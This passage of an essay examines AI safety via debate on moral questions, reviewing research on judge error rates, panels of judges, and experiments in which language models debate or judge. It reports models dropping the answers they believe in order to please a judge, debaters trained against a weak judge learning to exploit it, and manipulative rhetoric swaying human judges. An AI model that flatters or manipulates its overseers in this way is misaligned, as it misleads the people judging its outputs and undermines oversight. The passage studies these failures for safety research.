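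The designers can see which questions trained debaters ask, so they could measure *ε* against those questions instead. But they would then have to let Bob overwrite 60% of the answers, and Alice could hardly ever win. Even without any dishonesty, the trolley debate moved from an ordinary emergency to looping tracks and diverted floods, about which few judges have reliable intuitions.

The same reader asked how anyone could choose *ε* by experiment, since many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that researchers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with plenty of time. If they know *μ*, they can compare a judge's quick answers with these better ones to roughly estimate the error rate. Alternatively, they could raise *ε* until debate stopped being useful for some task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little.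 Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing".

The first reply works only for errors that more effort would correct. A team of bishops, judges and professors who spent a year on women's suffrage in 1890 might have agreed with the landowner, and by that standard his error rate would have been near zero. The second reply gives the largest *ε* at which debate is still useful, but that could be 2% when the judge is wrong about 20% of the questions.

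Other ways of modelling fallible people have the same problem. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person checks a model's claims round by round, and the guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Whoever applies the method has to supply both rates. When a moral check consists of asking whether something seems wrong, the first rate is as hard to estimate as *ε*.

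In another exchange, a critic worried that people readily accept wrong philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. The critic added that we can see our formal theories are wrong about some questions, but can't formally say where they are right. Irving was more hopeful, though not confident. He compared philosophy to Newtonian physics, whose limits began to show long before anyone had relativity or quantum theory to replace it. A debate might likewise show that a question is outside the range where current theories are reliable, even if it couldn't produce a better theory. People would have to leave such questions unanswered, which Irving thinks is acceptable only if they don't need perfect answers to survive, for instance in a contest between rival AIs.

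The critic seems right that nobody can draw a formal boundary, but Alice would not always need one. The landowner's loyalty to the queen and his respect for the widow's property were signs that his view of women fitted badly with his other beliefs. A judge who noticed such signs might at least decline to give a verdict, though a judge with the same habit of mind as Mill's opponents would not.

### Adding more judges

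Most oversight protocols assume that one person can judge each small question correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this for hard research problems, where experts may disagree even about the subproblems. An obvious response is to have several people vote on each question.

By Condorcet's jury theorem, a panel's majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if the judges err independently and each is right with the same probability *p*, above 50%. A panel of three reaches the right verdict with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, the formula that *Augur* (2026) uses for a panel of AI judges. If *p* is 60%, this is about 65%, and the accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If *p* is below 50%, the accuracy approaches zero as the panel grows.

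| Number of independent judges | Panel's accuracy if each is right 60% of the time | Panel's accuracy if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Majority voting therefore improves accuracy when individual judges are right more than 50% of the time and reduces it when they are right less often. Irving and Askell mention the theorem because majority votes can turn weakly bad judgements into worse ones.

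The theorem also requires the judges' mistakes to be independent, which they aren't if the judges share a moral error. If nine judges learned the same prejudice as children, they will all make the same mistake, and the panel will do no better than one of them. According to *Cognitive Cells* (2026), copies of one AI model are the extreme case, a "maximally correlated ensemble". Nine copies will all give the same answer, apart from random variation.

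A panel can score higher than a single judge on a test overall while doing worse on the questions that matter. Suppose three quarters of the test questions are ordinary, and each judge is right about them 75% of the time. The other quarter touch on a common prejudice, and each judge is right about those only 15% of the time. A single judge is then right 60% of the time overall. If mistakes are independent within each group of questions, a panel of nine is right about 71% of the time. But its accuracy on the questions touched by prejudice is only 0.6%, so it would almost never side with Alice.

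UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda that names "moral blind spots" as one source of systematic error, asks whether it would help to give confident judges more weight or let judges talk before they decide, instead of just counting votes. Weighting by confidence is useful when people can tell that they are guessing. But on women's suffrage in 1890, it would have given the most weight to the judges who found the answer obvious. Discussion might lead a mistaken minority to correct itself or a correct minority to give in. In panels of similar judges, correct minorities gave in more often than mistaken ones corrected themselves, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), but diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

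The natural remedy is to use judges with different backgrounds, because they should make different mistakes. Jacob Pfau, who works on scalable oversight, says we can trust human science, even though individual scientists' judgement is fallible, because separate groups err in different ways and criticise one another. He fears that research by one AI model, or a few closely related ones, would lose this protection.

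Suppose four of the nine judges don't share the prejudice and are right 90% of the time on the questions it affects, while the other five are still right 15% of the time. The panel's accuracy on those questions rises from 0.6% to about 41%. If a fifth unprejudiced judge replaces one of the prejudiced ones, it rises to about 76%. So a panel can reach the right answer even when some judges are prejudiced, as long as enough of them don't share the same prejudice.

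Somebody has to choose the judges, and disagreement alone doesn't show who is mistaken. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argued that people's judgements enter every stage of alignment training, yet researchers have examined them remarkably little. They want research on how to amplify human supervision so that it stays reliable when AI systems exceed unaided human expertise. The five bottlenecks they identify include biased, context-sensitive judgement and plural, contested values. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, also by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, adds that values aren't a fixed target because they vary between people and cultures and change over time.

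A panel should treat these two bottlenecks differently. The other judges should outvote a judge who is biased, but outvoting one who holds different, reasonable values may just impose the majority's values. The landowner would certainly have said that he and Alice disagreed about values, and counting votes can't show whether he was right.

It is also hard to tell from the outside whose judgement will be independent. Ordinary English juries in 1890 were all male, so adding women to the panel would have been the obvious reform. It would probably have helped Alice, but less than she might have hoped, since more than a hundred prominent women had signed a public appeal in 1889 against giving women the vote.

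## What have experiments on debate found?

Nobody can grade the answer in a moral debate as right or wrong, as they could with Alice's count of the primes. So *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the most direct experiment on moral questions, tested whether language models argue better for answers they believe.

Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each of the 300 subjective questions five times, then answered reworded versions. The researchers treated a model's most frequent answer as its belief and dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer. This left 145 questions, most of them moral dilemmas. One question was whether a scientist should keep working on a project after realising that the military will probably use it for mass destruction.

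The models then debated one another in pairs. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the answer they believed. The strongest debater overall was o3, but in debates with alternating turns, Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well when both argued for what they believed. Sonnet 4 fell behind because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs.

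In a separate comparison, however, GPT-5-chat usually rated a model's argument for an answer the model did not believe as clearer, more relevant and better supported than the same model's argument for the opposite answer, which it did believe. GPT-5-chat did not know which answer the model believed. The researchers suggest that lying may produce more elaborate arguments because it takes more effort, though they doubt that findings about human liars carry over to AI.

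The models also often abandoned the answer they believed for one they expected the judge to prefer. In some debates, one model could choose which answer to defend after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with that model's belief. For example, a model that put duty before revenge would read that the judge was vindictive and sympathetic to vigilantes. Models rarely switched when they had no description. The real judge had no such personality and had instructions to be objective. If both debaters could choose freely, both might defend the answer they expected the judge to favour instead of the one they believed.

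### Did the believed side win by refutation?

The researchers conclude that their results support the refutation advantage. But the believed answers might have won because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, believed them too. AI companies train their models on similar text and reward them for similar behaviour, so the judge probably shares many of the debaters' moral views. If it agreed with them on 85 of 100 questions and never changed its mind, the believed side would win 85% of the time without refuting anything.

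The judge's verdicts fit this explanation. The judge ruled on each question many times, with different debaters, and usually picked the same answer. Even a judge who tossed a coin would usually pick one answer slightly more often than the other, and the last column of the table shows how much consistency would arise by chance.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share for the judge's more frequent answer | Share expected from coin tosses |
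|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate with alternating turns | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate with simultaneous turns | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The researchers infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. But a judge with no prior beliefs could be just as consistent if one side always had much better arguments. The researchers did not ask the judge for its opinion before the debates, so we can't tell how often a debate changed it.

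The choice of questions also makes a shared opinion likely. The published examples include a court judge who could take a bribe to free a defendant, a personal trainer who could invent qualifications, and a shopper who could make fun of someone's height. Few debate judges would need to hear arguments to answer these. Dropping every question on which a model's answers varied probably removed many of the harder ones.

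Models can share leanings even on questions that divide people. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, gave four models 131 disputes about relationships on which human raters had split evenly between blaming the storyteller and blaming the others. Three of the models leaned towards blaming the storyteller, whatever age, nationality or politics the researchers told them to adopt. The fourth, Qwen3, did not share this lean. The lean could be small, as with GPT-4o, which averaged 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, when it had no assigned character.

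*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) tested five models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions without a consensus, 143 of them moral dilemmas. The models could call a question debatable when answering directly and declare a tie when judging a debate. On moral dilemmas, they nearly always took sides more often after a debate than when answering directly. They often reasoned as utilitarians, for example by preferring to save more lives.

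Changing the debaters hardly affected how often a judge declared a tie. Radharapu and colleagues infer from this that judges keep their initial stance no matter who is debating. They may be right, but a steady rate of ties doesn't show that the judge kept choosing the same side.

### How to separate belief from shared leanings

A better experiment would record the judge's opinion first and use questions on which the debaters disagree. Two models, one that believes an answer and one that doesn't, could then argue for it in separate debates before the same judge. Suppose the answer is that a doctor should keep a patient's secret. The win rates below are invented to show what each explanation predicts.

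| Judge's opinion beforehand | Model arguing for secrecy | Wins if only the judge's opinion matters | Wins if belief also helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| For secrecy | Believes in it | 85% | 90% |
| For secrecy | Does not | 85% | 75% |
| Against secrecy | Believes in it | 15% | 30% |
| Against secrecy | Does not | 15% | 10% |

If debaters who believed the side they argued did better than those who didn't before the same judge, the judge's opinion could not explain the difference. The believers might be better debaters, so each model would have to argue for the side it believes on some questions and against it on others. Some debates should also stop after the opening statements. If believers gained an advantage only when debaters could reply to each other, refutation would be the likely cause.

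Even this result would concern only the everyday sense of lying, so a model that sincerely defended slavery would enjoy the same advantage.

### Do models that disagree come to agree?

In other experiments there is no judge, and the models try to reach a verdict together. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used the 1,000 everyday disputes that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model in a pair gave one of five verdicts, read the other's reasons and gave a verdict again, for up to four rounds.

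Depending on the pair, the models agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the disputes and never agreed on 9% to 17%. The table shows the two pairs that included GPT-4.1.

| GPT-4.1's partner | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | GPT-4.1 changed its verdict | Partner changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | 3.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | 0.6% | 41.2% |

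When GPT-4.1 and Claude disagreed at first, they reached agreement 72% of the time. GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its position, so they nearly always agreed because Claude changed its own. The high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that argument succeeded.

When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 was the most ready to follow another model's verdict, even though it had been the most stubborn about its own earlier verdicts. It agreed straight away in nearly 90% of disputes when Claude gave its verdict first, whereas Claude agreed straight away in only about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. Which view prevailed depended heavily on the order of speaking, which has nothing to do with who was to blame.

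The models' reasons converged along with their verdicts. Another model labelled the values in each explanation, such as honesty or personal autonomy. The overlap between two models' values rose by 30% to 60% when they overcame an initial disagreement, and by 6% to 17% when they failed to agree. The new values may have persuaded them, or they may have changed their verdicts first and then adopted reasons to match.

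GPT-4.1 initially cleared the storyteller in about four disputes out of five, whereas GPT-4o leaned slightly towards blame in the relationship disputes. The two experiments used different disputes and answer options, so a leaning found in one setting may not appear in another. Researchers should measure a judge's leaning on the questions they intend to use.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen had told the models to look for the correct verdict. When the researchers told them to focus on convincing the opponent instead, the models changed their verdicts less often and agreed much less. AI safety debate is more like the second version, because it rewards debaters for winning.

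Agreement was even rarer when models spoke for people with different interests. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), models played the people affected by an ethical problem and chose from a fixed list of actions. After three rounds of debate, all of them agreed in only 6% of cases. A moderator then combined their positions into a proposal. None of the models rejected it outright, but each wanted a different change. In a further test, a moderator's synthesis followed by a vote brought full agreement in 35 of the 38 debates that needed it. Compromise therefore produced agreement that argument had not, but AI safety debate does not allow compromise.

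Even full agreement may only show that the models have shifted in the same direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared models that discussed a moral scenario with models that considered it alone. After the discussion, each model privately rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Discussion made the models more utilitarian. Before their agreement could count as evidence for the utilitarian answer, it would have to be shown that the shift was towards the truth.

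### How easily do people change their moral views?

Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might be unwilling to give up mistaken moral sentiments, but several experiments suggest that people change their moral judgements fairly easily. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults judged the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem, then read a model's arguments against their answers. About 32% reversed their judgement about the switch and 37% about the footbridge. The researchers had expected people to be more stubborn about the footbridge, where emotion supposedly has more influence, but the difference was not significant.

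In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement. The chatbot could make people stricter or more lenient, and the effects were large and even larger two weeks later. A control chatbot did not change people's judgements, although they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing and did not notice that one was trying to persuade them.

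Advice may change people's moral judgments even without an argument. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people received advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, sometimes with a reason and sometimes without. Both kinds of advice influenced what they thought was right.

People's moral views can change, so a debate might correct a mistaken judge like the English landowner. But in the chatbot study people moved in whichever direction the chatbot pushed, so the fact that they changed their views is not evidence that they were moving towards the truth. None of these three experiments had a second AI arguing for the other side. If two AIs gave opposing advice, the advice might cancel out and leave the judge to consider the reasons, or the judge might follow whichever AI sounded more authoritative.

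### What happens when there is a right answer?

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change judged disputed factual claims after hearing either two AI advisers on opposite sides (debate) or only one adviser (consultancy). Debate improved their accuracy and beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points. It helped people with mainstream beliefs most, by up to 15.2 points on COVID-19 claims. Sceptics who had started with the wrong answer also moved towards the right one, but accuracy rose by only 4.7 points.

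*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and collected 507 human judgements across its experiments. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their subject, and the debaters did not know which judges did. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after they heard the arguments.

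| Judge | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people was statistically significant. Some of it may be luck, because people who start at 41.3% on two-way questions would get closer to 50% just by guessing again. The debate group started 10 points behind the consultancy group and ended about 9 points ahead. Debate also helped GPT-5.2 significantly and harmed Gemma, a much smaller model. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance.

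The researchers then instructed some model judges to hold a true or false general belief. With a true belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after debate. With a false one, it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. So debate strengthened whichever belief this judge started with, much as Irving and Askell feared when they called debate an amplifier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but it was still wrong about four times out of five. These debates were about questions of fact. A judge's false moral belief may be harder to correct, because the honest side may have no fact that contradicts it.

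Asking people how confident they were helped to identify reliable verdicts. Human judgements made after reading a debate on the same subtopic were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Confidence might not indicate reliability in the same way for moral judgements, since the landowner would have been very sure of his.

Researchers could use the same balanced design for moral questions, even though they couldn't measure accuracy. Suppose 100 people who support assisted dying and 100 who oppose it read the same debates. If 40 opponents and 10 supporters change sides, the number of supporters rises to 130, so the debates have moved an evenly split group towards support. If 25 people change in each direction, the debates have changed minds without favouring either answer, as we would expect in a standoff. The first result would show that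 one side had an advantage with these judges, but not that it was right.

### Rhetoric, evidence and speaking order

A skilled speaker might be able to overcome any advantage that debate gives to truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories that had known culprits. One model argued that the culprit was guilty, and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit common weaknesses in human judgement.

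The rhetoric shifted 369 judges' verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so less carefully chosen rhetoric might have less effect. But they also told the debaters which techniques to use, and debaters could learn more effective ones through training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes an experiment in which training debaters with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

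Judges who correctly identified the manipulating side were less likely to believe it, choosing it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. But only 30% of judges identified it.

Among judges who wrote down their reasons, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity, were right 46% of the time. This is a correlation, and better detectives may simply pay more attention to physical evidence. But it fits the idea that the true side gains most from evidence the judge can check. A moral debate may include physical evidence, such as mosquito nets hanging over beds, but physical evidence can't show that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge.

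In the same experiment, speaking order strongly affected the verdicts. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won about 60% of the time whether or not it was telling the truth. The two accuracy figures average 52%, barely better than chance. The puzzles were hard because the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers most often thought guilty.

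The model judge in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* had the opposite bias. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and also had the last word, so we can't tell which of these helped.

Neither result justifies a general rule about speaking order. The detective experiment used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories rather than the order. The moral experiment used only one judge. But if people and models do have opposite biases, designers could not set a handicap for the second speaker by testing a model and then use it with human judges.

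The second-speaker bias can have reversed only a minority of the verdicts in these moral debates, because the judge still gave the same answer in 85.9% of them when the debaters took turns. Speaking order might matter much more on questions where the judge had no strong opinion, but the experiment probably included few of those.

### Must the debaters know more than the judge?

A stronger debater doesn't always help a weaker judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The table compares these debates with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution alone. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

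| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

Each of the five debaters could solve more problems than its judge, but only the first three pairs clearly benefited. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge did much less checking and tended to treat the objection as one more opinion to report. Because they tested only five pairs, the researchers offer this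 explanation as a hypothesis.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, perhaps because a judge who has seen an input that breaks a program doesn't need to hear the proposer's reply. In the trolley debate, however, Alice answers the surgeon case by drawing a distinction, which a judge who stopped listening after Bob's objection would miss. Rebuttals might therefore matter more in debates about moral questions, though they might just as easily confuse the judge.

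Earlier experiments also suggest that debaters need information the judge lacks. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate has worked well when the debaters could read a passage the judge couldn't see, and less well when the judge could see everything. In the footbridge case, the judge already knows everything Alice and Bob know about the trolley.

Debaters can know more than the judge about other parts of a moral argument. A debater may know how many patients would stop confiding in a doctor who broke a confidence, which the judge can check against a survey. A debater may also have noticed that a principle leads to a conclusion the judge would reject, which the judge can check by following the reasoning. Both conditions for a useful critic could then hold, even though the question is moral.

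It is less clear what it would mean for a debater to know more about the final intuition. If there are moral truths, a debater might see them more clearly than the judge. But Bob's claim that the push is wrong would still be testimony, which the judge could check only by consulting the intuition already in dispute.

If the right answer to a moral question is what the judge would think after long reflection, researchers could test whether a debater has information about that answer that the judge lacks. They could record judges' first answers to a set of questions, give the judges several weeks to think and read, and then ask again. The debater would have such information if its predictions matched the later answers better than the first answers did. The researchers would have to keep the debater away from the judges during those weeks, because it could otherwise make its predictions come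 true by persuading them.
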